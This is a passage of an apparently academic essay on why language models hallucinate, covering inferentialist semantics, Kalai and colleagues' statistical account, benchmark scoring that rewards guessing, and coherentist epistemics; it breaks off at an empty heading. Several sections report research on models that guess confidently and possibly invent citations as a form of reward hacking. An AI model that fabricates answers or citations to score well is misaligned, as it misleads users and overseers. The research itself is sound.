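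For example, suppose that writers are evenly split over whether John has zero, one, two or three cats, and can write only three sentences: "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". "At least two" followed by "at least one" has a probability of 1/8, the same as "at least two" written twice, so "at least two" entails "at least one". "At least one" followed by "at least two" also has a probability of 1/8, but "at least one" written twice has a probability of 3/8, so "at least one" doesn't entail "at least two".

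Real writers try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice emphasised. For writers who weigh those two goals against each other, the condition becomes:

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

Here "end" means the text stops. The left side compares adding y with stopping after x. If x entails y, y tells the reader nothing new, so the writer has no more reason to add it than to write y twice.

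The proof assumes a model that has learned these probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that someone who only counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ sentences to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly the size of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A model can generalise beyond its training data, but the test would still require good estimates for very rare texts.

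The proof also requires only that writers believe what they write, not that it is true. If they all believed that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem, a model could learn that "Peano proved it" entails "someone proved it" and still be wrong about who did. Entailment is also only part of a claim's inferential role. It covers what follows from the claim and, with "not", what the claim excludes. But the role also includes what entitles someone to make the claim, which need not entail it. If Ana sees an apple that looks red in daylight, she is entitled to call it red, but its looking red doesn't entail that it is.

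Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The models' probabilities distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, and on the general collections, models that predicted text better also tended to do better on this test. Under the theory, a sentence that already follows from the previous one should be a relatively unlikely continuation, but the models tended to make it more likely. Pairs whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" were an exception and followed the original theory.

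This is probably because people repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues searched several collections of text for sentences that already followed from the five before them. They found about one in 400 on Wikipedia and one in 50 in a collection of news articles. If writers always avoided redundancy, the rate should have been below about one in 20,000. The proof still holds for writers who avoid redundancy, but real writers are more redundant than it assumes. Even so, the models' probabilities carried information about what follows from what. This supports the inferentialist's claim that text can teach a model part of a sentence's inferential role. The test did not measure whether models that track entailment better also make fewer false statements.

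### Can approval make a claim true?

If a model has no contact with things, it is unclear what should make its claims true. Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory, on which truth is established within the practices that models and people share. For a chatbot, they find this in human feedback, where a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. For each pair, it incurs the penalty

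−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where r is the score it gives an answer and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Arai and Tsugawa compare negative feedback to the sanctions that speakers impose on each other. They extend the idea to training in which models judge other models, with no humans present.

The penalty depends only on which answer the judges preferred. If they prefer "Apples are rainbow-coloured", training will push the model towards saying so, and a simple consensus theory would count the statement as true. On that theory, an invented birthday would be correct if every judge accepted it. Arai and Tsugawa don't seem to accept this consistently, because they also describe hallucinations as departures from actual facts. That description makes sense only if the facts can differ from what people approve of.

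Brandom's own theory avoids this problem. Ben can regard Ana as entitled to her claim and still think it false, and he can take the same attitude to a whole community that has been looking at the apple under a red bulb. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom uses incompatibility to separate the content of a claim from anyone's right to make it. Applied to the apple, his argument is that "This apple is green" is incompatible with "This apple is red" but compatible with "Everyone approves of the claim that this apple is red". The last two claims therefore have different contents, and one can be true while the other is false.

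This answers what Wright (2010) calls the Objectivity question in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*. Whether someone may assert a claim depends on their information, but the claim is typically not about them or their information. A theory that starts from the right to assert must explain how this is possible.

To explain what makes a claim correct, Brandom says that correct inferences about electrons depend on what electrons are actually like, and not just on which inferences people endorse. A speaker can decide whether to use the word "molybdenum", but not what follows from it. He wants a kind of correctness in which authority lies with "the things we are talking about".

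Critics doubt that scorekeeping can provide this. *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* assigns the task to conceptual realism, the view in Brandom's later work that the world has a conceptual structure independently of us. Arai and Tsugawa side with Jürgen Habermas, who objected that claims about the world "in itself" undermine an account that starts from discourse. The incompatibility argument seems enough to show that approval and truth are different, even if it doesn't explain what truth is. Inferentialists who accept it need some way to find out when an approved claim is false, which for claims about apples requires looking at the apples.

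### Do models make assertions?

Some inferentialists think the theory doesn't apply to models at all. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a model produces claims that people use as reasons, but that only the people in the exchange keep score or answer for what it produces. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, relies on the difference between following a rule and merely behaving in line with it. Adults who correct a child treat the child as answerable for what it said, whereas human feedback, in Sambrotta's view, only adjusts a model's statistical patterns.

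Sambrotta concludes that chatbots simulate assertion. They don't assert on someone else's behalf, because usually no identifiable person stands behind the claim. They also differ from young children who have partly mastered assertion, because they respond only to statistics about words, not to norms of inference. That contrast between statistics and norms may not hold, because statistics about words also carry information about entailment.

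Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds. People who assert things to each other cooperate, which involves respecting what the listener wants to know. Speakers who show this respect are owed respect in return. We don't owe present-day chatbots that respect, so they can't be cooperating and can't assert. Defenders of machine assertion argue that if an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it is also one when a computer produces the same words over the same loudspeaker.

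Almotahari suggests that models may instead convey knowledge as reliable clocks do. A clock can be right or wrong about the time without promising anyone that it is right. Similarly, we can measure a model's factual reliability even if it never asserts anything in Almotahari's demanding sense.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), that we could develop a notion of assertion that fits machines. Under one definition they discuss, to assert something is to commit to withdrawing it if it is shown to be untrue. Chatbots often retract a claim when a user corrects them. But the retraction normally doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next user may receive the same falsehood. A system that retracted a claim whenever anyone objected would also retract true claims.

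Fenoglio explains hallucination as fluent text without entitlement. But on Fenoglio's view, everything a model produces lacks entitlement, including the true sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so a lack of entitlement can't explain why some outputs are false and others true. Fenoglio adds that no behaviour could show that a model had acquired entitlements, because having them depends on the model's position in a practice, not on what it can do.

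Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, draws a more useful distinction between sensitivity to linguistic norms, which models have to a high degree, and responsibility for claims, which they don't take. Sensitivity can vary between models, so it could affect errors. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies the idea to individual claims by comparing how strongly a text states a claim with how much support the claim has. If a model overstates a finding, readers may conclude that the effect is large and the evidence settled, and then reason from there. Researchers can look for this mismatch between strength and support whether or not the model is answerable for it.

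In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau (2026) argues that debates about grounding and reference leave factuality largely unresolved, because a model can refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims. Poibeau focuses instead on assertion, commitment and accountability. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Anyone tracking the model's commitments could tell that at least two were false without knowing anything about Kalai, since a person has only one birthday. But if the model had answered 3 July every time, its answers would have been consistent and still wrong.

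Accountability wouldn't have given the model the date either. A person who must answer for every claim but has never come across Kalai's birthday is no more likely than the model to guess it. Such a person can, however, recognise that they aren't entitled to assert any date, and say that they don't know.

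## The statistical account of error, and what the three accounts predict

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors about facts that the training text rarely states, and that these errors survive later training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Their explanation would hold whether or not "Gödel" refers to Gödel in a model's output, and whether or not the model is entitled to its claims.

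### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues begin with judging whether a statement is valid, an easier task than writing. They divide a set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Half the items in the test are valid statements, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. They assume that the training text contains no errors.

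Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If |E| is the number of possible errors, we count the model as accepting a statement when its probability is above 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_judge is the share of test items it misjudges, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

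Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone the training text never mentions. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information about the person, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it counts as rejecting all of them. It is therefore wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, and err_judge is 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This is just below the actual error rate of a model that picks dates at random, which is 364/365.

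The proof covers two ways of misjudging a statement. If a model gives a falsehood a probability above the threshold, it will write that falsehood fairly often. If a calibrated model gives a true statement too little probability, the missing probability has to go to other statements, and most of those are false.

Judging whether a statement is true is hard when no pattern separates true statements from false ones. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call facts without such a pattern arbitrary. For example, no rule dictates that *The Shining* came out in 1977 (*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, 2026). Systematic facts, such as sums, follow from rules that a model can learn, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to get them wrong.

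### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing found a method that can estimate how common the facts missing from a training text are, even though nobody can list them. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more still to see.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The other 800 might cover 100 people, mentioned eight times each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though two-thirds of the people appear only once, because the rate is a share of statements, not of people. By Turing's estimate, about one in five further birthday statements from the same source would concern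 someone new. A model that imitates the source will therefore state an unfamiliar person's birthday about one time in five, and will nearly always get it wrong, so at least about 20% of its birthday statements should be false.

The number of people who appear once, here 200, indicates how many others the text leaves out. The errors need not be about those 200, since a model may remember a birthday from a single mention.

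For arbitrary facts, the full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the example only illustrates the idea. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, a perfectly calibrated model would err at least about 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum.

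### The calibration condition

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The theorem uses a weaker condition, which concerns all the statements to which a model gives a probability above the threshold. δ is the difference between how often the model produces these statements and how often the source of its training text does. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model produced these statements too rarely, the training software could reduce the training penalty by raising all their probabilities together, so it would keep adjusting the model.

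A model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, give the example of a model that always replies "I don't know". It is never wrong, but its δ is close to 1. A more useful model might give the birthdays it has learned and decline to answer for the rest. In the example above, the source would state an unfamiliar person's birthday one time in five. Because this model never would, its δ is about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate and brings the minimum down to zero.

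The theorem shows that a model has to stop imitating its training text to be reliable about arbitrary facts. Post-training can bring this about, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

Poor calibration helps only if it stops the model from producing new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that produces statements absent from its training text will almost certainly produce false ones, however large that text is. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for statements about birthdays but not for sums.

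In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the one before it. As the share of facts appearing once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The increase was smaller than the singleton rate alone would suggest, but calibration also got worse, so the result is compatible with the theorem. In further experiments, including some on language models, they deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced errors by up to 40%.

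### What the theorem does not cover

Real training text contains falsehoods, and models copy some of them. The theorem leaves these copied errors out.

It also explains little about errors that come from a poor model rather than missing information. Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one D.

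Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicise their work, so most titles probably appear many times in the training text, and the singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often invented references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate, but something else must be causing the errors. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, suggest limited memory. They prove that if a model lacks the memory to store a set of random facts exactly, it does best by the standard of its training when it is confident about all the facts and also about some falsehoods. A model could then be wrong about things it had read repeatedly.

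Finally, the theorem assumes that statements are already divided into valid ones and errors. Das and Srivastava note that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no semantic notion of truth, because a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text might produce. A referentialist and an inferentialist could both accept the mathematics and still disagree about what makes a statement true.

### Why scoring favours guesses

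Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for an unfamiliar birthday, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

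A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The average score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so t acts as a confidence threshold. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the same guess would average 0.6.

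The best threshold depends on the stakes. Inventing a meaning for an obscure acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Whether models' answers follow a stated threshold is an empirical question.

Developers use test scores to decide which methods to adopt, so a test's scoring can affect even models that are not trained on it. To illustrate this, Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each error carried a one-point penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the model more reliable.

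### Objections to the statistical account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next token. On this view, rewards change a model's style, but the model will continue to produce falsehoods. However, "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more likely after some questions than after others. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, abstains far more often than the older o4-mini. The scoring argument requires only that training can shift these probabilities, not that a model deliberates.

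More seriously, a threshold catches an error only when the model's confidence is low. *HACK* (2025) found that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of their hallucinations about facts they had learned. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), models trained to abstain when their confidence was low still gave confident wrong answers to 36% of all questions. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested were overconfident too. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, each scored below zero, so it would have done better to decline every question. Penalties at least expose this overconfidence, which accuracy scores hide. But a model can't follow the best policy unless its confidence roughly matches its chance of being right, and the scoring argument offers no method for achieving that.

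Wei Xing argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that confidence thresholds would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. This may be a good reason not to set a high threshold everywhere, but it hardly counts against the statistical account, because if users dislike abstentions, developers have one more reason to reward guesses.

It is also unclear how much of the problem rewards cause. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to open-weight models at different stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi expected that if models had learned to invent citations because well-sourced answers earn rewards, the increase would be greatest where the incentive was strongest, but it wasn't. Models might also invent citations when asked for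 them because they had learned to follow instructions, so Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven".

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them an average of 24% worse at abstaining. This result fits the scoring argument, but neither study changed the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same.

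### Predictions from the three accounts

The table below gives the assumption that connects each account to error, followed by what the account predicts. The referentialist column uses the strict version, which requires contact with things, because externalism predicts little beyond confusion between people who share a name. "Coherence training" means training a model to make its claims consistent and mutually supporting.

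| | Referentialist | Inferentialist | Statistical | Can the result separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption needed** | Errors come from lack of contact with things. Plentiful text can replace contact for dates, but not for appearances. | False claims usually conflict with other claims or lack support from them, and a model that tracks this will drop them. | Models reproduce what their training data often states, true or false, and learn to answer in whatever way scores well. | |
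| **Rare facts** | More errors | More errors | More errors | **No, all agree** |
| **Popular misconceptions** | Models repeat them | Models reject those that conflict with much else they have learned | Models repeat them, more so the commoner they are | Yes |
| **How things look** | More errors than about dates that the text states equally often | No special difficulty if other claims bear on the answer | No special difficulty if the text states the facts equally often | Yes |
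| **Coherence training** | Little effect | Fewer errors | Fewer errors on systematic facts, no new knowledge of arbitrary ones | Yes |
| **Retrieval** | Fewer errors about dates and similar facts | Fewer errors, because documents supply support | Fewer errors when the search finds the answer | **No, all agree about dates** |
| **Images** | Fewer errors about appearance | Fewer errors about appearance, if the model treats pictures as observations | Fewer errors about whatever the images show | **No, all agree about appearance** |
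| **Changed rewards** | No more correct answers, and no prediction about abstention | Fewer errors, if the rewards favour supported claims | Fewer errors and more abstentions when errors cost more | Only weakly |

All three accounts predict errors about rare facts, but for different reasons. A referentialist can say that there is too little text to make up for the missing contact, and an inferentialist can say that too few other claims bear on the answer. So a model's failure on obscure birthdays does not support the statistical account over the other two, even though only that account gives a minimum error rate.

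Misconceptions should be more informative, because here the inferentialist's prediction differs from the other two. As Terven and colleagues point out, a model that repeats a familiar human misconception is not guessing at random. But post-training removes some common misconceptions, as Kalai and colleagues note, so a clean test would use a model with only pretraining.

Tests of what a model knows about appearance have to account for how often people write such facts down. Writers may seldom mention what everyone can see, in which case the statistical account would also predict errors. Training on images has a similar problem, because it adds information as well as a link to the senses. A fairer experiment would train one model on pictures and another on written descriptions of everything relevant in them. The referentialist expects the model trained on pictures to do better, while the statistical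 account gives no reason to expect a difference if the pictures and descriptions convey the same facts equally often.

Coherence training is the most direct test of the inferentialist's assumption. It could well help with sums, where the statistical account also allows for improvement. With birthdays, a model that gave three different dates might learn to give one wrong date every time, or to answer "I don't know". The inferentialist needs the second result, which requires the model to detect that it lacks support for any date as well as to stop contradicting itself.

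## When agreement among claims is evidence that they are true

The inferentialist expects coherence training to reduce errors because false claims usually conflict with other claims or lack support from them. Philosophers have debated a similar idea about people's beliefs, which coherentists say are justified by fitting together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains, most modern coherentists do not think that coherence makes a belief true. Many still treat it as a sign of truth.

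In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set of claims as "congruent" if each is more probable given the rest than it is on its own. Suppose John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, but each is more likely if the other two are true.

### The coherent fiction

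The oldest objection to coherentism is that coherence is a relation among claims, so a set of claims can have it without any connection to the world. A good detective novel may be more coherent than the police file on a real robbery. And for any coherent system of beliefs, there seem to be others, just as coherent, that contradict it. One example would be a training text in which an editor has changed every mention of the colour of apples. Unlike Putnam's swap of Gödel and Peano, this edit makes some sentences false.

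Laurence BonJour tried to answer the objection in 1985 by giving observation a role in justification. Some beliefs occur to people without inference, as when Ana looks at an apple and believes it is red. Under BonJour's Observation Requirement, a justified system must include beliefs of this kind, and the rest of the system must support the view that they are usually true. Ana might remember, for instance, that she has rarely been wrong about colours in daylight.

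A novelist can meet this requirement too, by writing about a narrator who has good eyesight and knows it. BonJour replied that somebody must actually believe the system and live by it, and that an arbitrary fiction would soon conflict with the beliefs that person formed involuntarily. He withdrew this reply in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), because people need direct awareness of their own minds to know which beliefs are involuntary, and a strict coherentist can appeal only to further beliefs. He concluded that coherentism can provide a "semblance" of input from the world but cannot guarantee actual input. A text-trained model can easily produce this semblance, because it has read many sentences like "I looked, and the apple was red" and can write more of them when nobody has looked.

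Donald Davidson argued that a mostly false system of beliefs is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he held that in the plainest cases a belief is about whatever causes it. My belief that there is a bird outside the window is about the bird because the bird caused it. Someone trying to understand a stranger's language has to look for things they both respond to and assume that the stranger is mostly right about them. Otherwise there would be no way to tell what the stranger's words meant. On this view, a thoroughly false novel could not be anyone's whole set of beliefs.

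Davidson's argument is of limited help with language models. *Davidson, Skepticism and the Pragmatics of Justification* objects that it leaves open whether we have beliefs at all, and whether models have beliefs is in dispute. Davidson denied thoughts to "Swampman", an exact replica of him created by a chance lightning strike, because the replica lacks the right causal history. Even if the argument did cover models, a speaker who is right about most things can still be wrong about every obscure birthday.

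John McDowell complained that in Davidson's account the world can cause beliefs but can't give anyone a reason for them, which leaves thought "frictionless spinning in a void". *Human Nature?* (Wright, 1996) describes the problem as a seesaw between Davidson's position and the Myth of the Given, the idea that raw sensation can justify a belief although it has no conceptual content. McDowell avoids both by saying that experience already has conceptual content, so seeing that an apple is red can itself be a reason to believe that it is.

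McDowell may be right about justification, but his complaint has little bearing on how often claims are true. A thermometer has no reasons for its reading, yet it is accurate because the temperature causes the reading. Claims are reliable only if the world influences them somehow, and a simple model of witnesses shows how little influence can be enough.

### Two witnesses and a number plate

C. I. Lewis imagined unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report alone might be weak evidence. But there are many possible false stories, so witnesses who were making things up would be unlikely to choose the same one.

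Suppose two people glimpse the number plate of a car as it drives away. The last digit could be any of ten, all equally likely. Each witness gets it right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong digits at random. If they agree without having talked to each other, then

P(right, given that they agree) = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/9)

Suppose two witnesses independently report a digit, each is right with probability r, and a wrong witness is equally likely to name any of the nine other digits. Both are right with probability r². Both are wrong with probability (1 − r)², but then they name the same wrong digit only one time in nine. If r = 0.3, they agree on the right digit with probability 0.09 and on a wrong one with probability about 0.054. The digit they agree on is therefore right with probability 0.09/0.144, or about 0.62, even though each witness alone is right only 30%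 of the time.

The general formula, which replaces the 9 with one less than the number of possible answers, comes from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Van Cleve discusses it in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*. With a hundred possible answers, agreement at r = 0.3 makes the answer about 95% likely to be right, because witnesses are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by coincidence. With only two possible answers, agreement between witnesses who are right 60% of the time makes the answer just 69% likely to be right.

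The formula bears on a dispute between Lewis and BonJour. Lewis held that reports must have some credibility of their own before agreement can add to it. BonJour thought they need none, and that even the agreement of habitual liars could eventually show that they were telling the truth. He was right that agreement can be evidence even when witnesses are wrong more often than not. But at r = 0.1 the witnesses are guessing, and a digit they agree on is right with probability 0.10, the same as before they reported it. When r is below 0.1, agreement makes the digit less likely to be right.

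*The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) states the general rule that independent reports that are useless individually are also useless together. If a report doesn't change the probability of a claim, the witness was equally likely to make it whether the claim was true or false. For independent witnesses these probabilities multiply, so their agreement is also equally likely either way and is no evidence for the claim.

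Huemer once accepted this argument against coherentism but later rejected it. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he defends the coherentist's claim that agreement can justify a belief with no independent support. He suggests that the coherentist need only say that a report provides no evidence when the second witness fails to back it up. Agreement can then raise the probability that the report is true. But the first report then already raises that probability a little before the second witness speaks, because the second might agree. The first report therefore has some credibility in the ordinary sense.

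### Copying and shared myths

The result changes sharply if the witnesses' errors are connected. The table gives the probability that a digit is right when both witnesses name it, for three ways the witnesses can err.

| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, scattered over nine digits | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| The second witness copies the first | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
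| Independent witnesses whose errors all fall on one digit | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

A copied report adds no evidence, so the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.3. Even the possibility of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence. At r = 0.3, agreement raises that probability to 0.62 if the witnesses are known to be independent. If there is one chance in ten that the second witness copied the first, it rises only to 0.48, and if the chance is one in two, only to 0.34.

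In the last row, no witness copies another, but everyone who is wrong believes the same myth. Both witnesses are right with probability 0.09 and both repeat the myth with probability 0.49, so a digit they agree on is less likely to be right than one reported by a single witness. Each additional witness who agrees lowers the probability further. With three, it is 0.07, whereas it would be 0.86 if the errors were scattered.

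This also explains why a novel's coherence is no evidence that its story is true, since the same author invented all its witnesses. Van Cleve remarks that agreement in a courtroom would count for little if we had reason to think the whole trial was happening in a dream or a novel.

### The impossibility results

The two witnesses say exactly the same thing in every cell of that table, so their statements are equally coherent, yet the probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.90. Philosophers have still asked whether more coherence means a higher probability of truth when the sources are equally good and independent.

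One proposed measure of coherence shows how far two claims agree. It divides the probability that both are true by the probability that at least one is, so it equals 1 whenever the claims are the same. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, shows how striking the agreement is. It divides the probability that both are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If two witnesses name the same digit, and all ten digits are equally likely, the result is 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 10. It would be higher if there were more options to choose from.

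*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) shows that no measure of coherence can always rank sets of claims by how likely they are to be true after sources report them. It compares two sets of three claims, called stories A and B, each with a 5% chance of being entirely true before any reports come in. "Weak" sources are twice as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and "strong" sources are ten times as likely.

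| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| **All true, given reports from weak sources** | **0.17** | **0.15** |
| **All true, given reports from strong sources** | **0.61** | **0.65** |

Strong sources rarely make two mistakes, so the main alternative to all the claims being true is that exactly one is false, which is less likely for story B than for story A. With weak sources, two mistakes are a real possibility, and story B's 0.70 counts against it. A coherence measure therefore gives the wrong answer for strong sources if it ranks A higher, and for weak sources if it ranks B higher.

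Olsson reached a similar result with two witnesses who report the same claim. Each is either perfectly reliable or random, and we don't know which. Take one claim with a prior probability of 1/2 and another with a prior of 1/10. If each witness has a 10% chance of being reliable, agreement raises the probability of the first claim to 0.60 and the second to 0.33. If the chance is 50%, the second claim ends up more probable than the first, at 0.93 compared with 0.90. Agreement on an unlikely claim is also evidence that the witnesses are reliable, and when they are more likely to be reliable to begin with, this can outweigh the claim's low prior.

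These theorems show that nobody can rank stories by probability from their coherence alone, which is a narrower result than "impossibility" suggests. They are consistent with the number-plate example, where agreement always helps if independent witnesses do better than chance. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that the result depends on what is held equal in the comparison, and that other plausible choices avoid it. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* responds to the problem by ranking one set above another only if the ranking holds at every level of reliability, and leaving other pairs unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one.

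A related puzzle matters more for language models. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. The two claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The longer story is more coherent, but three claims can't be more probable than two of them alone. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that Rick's report is new evidence, and that the longer story can be more probable given all three reports than the shorter one was given two. This reply doesn't apply when a model makes up the penguin to reconcile the first two claims, because the story becomes more coherent without any new evidence and includes another claim that could be false.

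### The training text as a crowd of witnesses

Suppose 1,000 documents give the year of a minor treaty, and ten years are plausible. If 300 documents have the right year and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine, each wrong year appears about 78 times. Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards these shares, so the right year gets about 0.30 and each wrong one about 0.08. A model that always gave its most probable answer would be right, even though most of the documents are wrong. If all 700 wrong documents gave the same year, the model would give that year instead.

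Pretraining here averages the authors' claims instead of combining them as evidence. Someone who knew that the thousand authors had worked independently, and that their errors were scattered, would be almost certain of the right year, but the model gives it a probability of only 0.30. The training penalty also doesn't distinguish a copy from an independent report. A hundred websites that repeat one encyclopaedia entry count a hundred times in training, although together they provide only one independent report.

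Coherence between different claims offers the inferentialist more hope. Many people have repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Others, with no interest in the myth, have recorded the wall's width, the Moon's distance and the smallest thing the eye can make out. Together, these figures show that seeing the wall from the Moon would be like seeing a human hair from several kilometres away. A model that made the connection could reject the myth without anyone correcting it. Any errors in the figures have nothing to do with the myth, so they are unlikely to combine in its favour.

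Making such connections takes general knowledge. Van Cleve gives the example of someone who remembers seeing and smelling a skunk in the night and finds the rubbish bin knocked over in the morning. The memories support each other only for someone who knows how skunks behave, which people learn from particular cases they remember. He follows Bertrand Russell in concluding that some memories must count as knowledge independently of coherence. A model is in a similar position because it learns claims and the generalisations that connect them from the same text. A widespread error about how things work could make false claims look well supported.

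Coherence helps least with facts that appear only once. If a birthday is mentioned once, there is no second source to confirm it, and very little else in the text bears on the exact day. For facts that appear more often, the witness model predicts that coherence should help when many sources were partly reliable and their errors were independent, and should fail when the errors were systematic. Experiments can test this by training models on texts with one kind of error or the other.

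### Does a reliable crowd count as grounding?

A referentialist can object that the inferentialist has tacitly assumed grounding. Ten digits are possible, so witnesses who are right 30% of the time are doing three times as well as chance. The obvious explanation is that some of them saw the plate. If none had, r would be 0.1 and their agreement would not be evidence, however carefully anyone reasoned about it. On this view, coherence makes better use of a connection with the world that somebody else has supplied.

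An inferentialist of Brandom's kind can accept all of this without conceding anything. Brandom's theory always included observation reports, and Ben can rely on Ana's report about an apple he hasn't seen. A model that weighs the reports in its training text against one another would be doing much the same, without having to observe anything itself. Only the hyperinferentialist, whose theory leaves out observation, has no answer, because inference alone can't recover a number plate that nobody saw, even though it can check a sum.

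The condition seems to be a modest form of grounding. It requires a causal and informational link between the facts and the authors, rather than the model, and it applies to whole claims. The witnesses have to say "seven" more often when the digit is a seven, but this requires no particular theory of what makes "seven" refer to seven. The two sides therefore agree that somebody must have had contact with the facts, but disagree about whether the model must. This disagreement matters in practice when the authors' contact was poor. If mud on the plate made an eight look like a three to everyone who saw it, and nothing else in their reports reveals the mistake, somebody has to check the car itself to correct it.

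## Experiments on coherence in language models

A language model's training text contains both scattered and shared errors. To find out whether training handles them differently, a researcher needs to know exactly which errors the text contains. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) therefore generated the text with a program and trained small models only on that text.

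### Random errors and a consistent false rule

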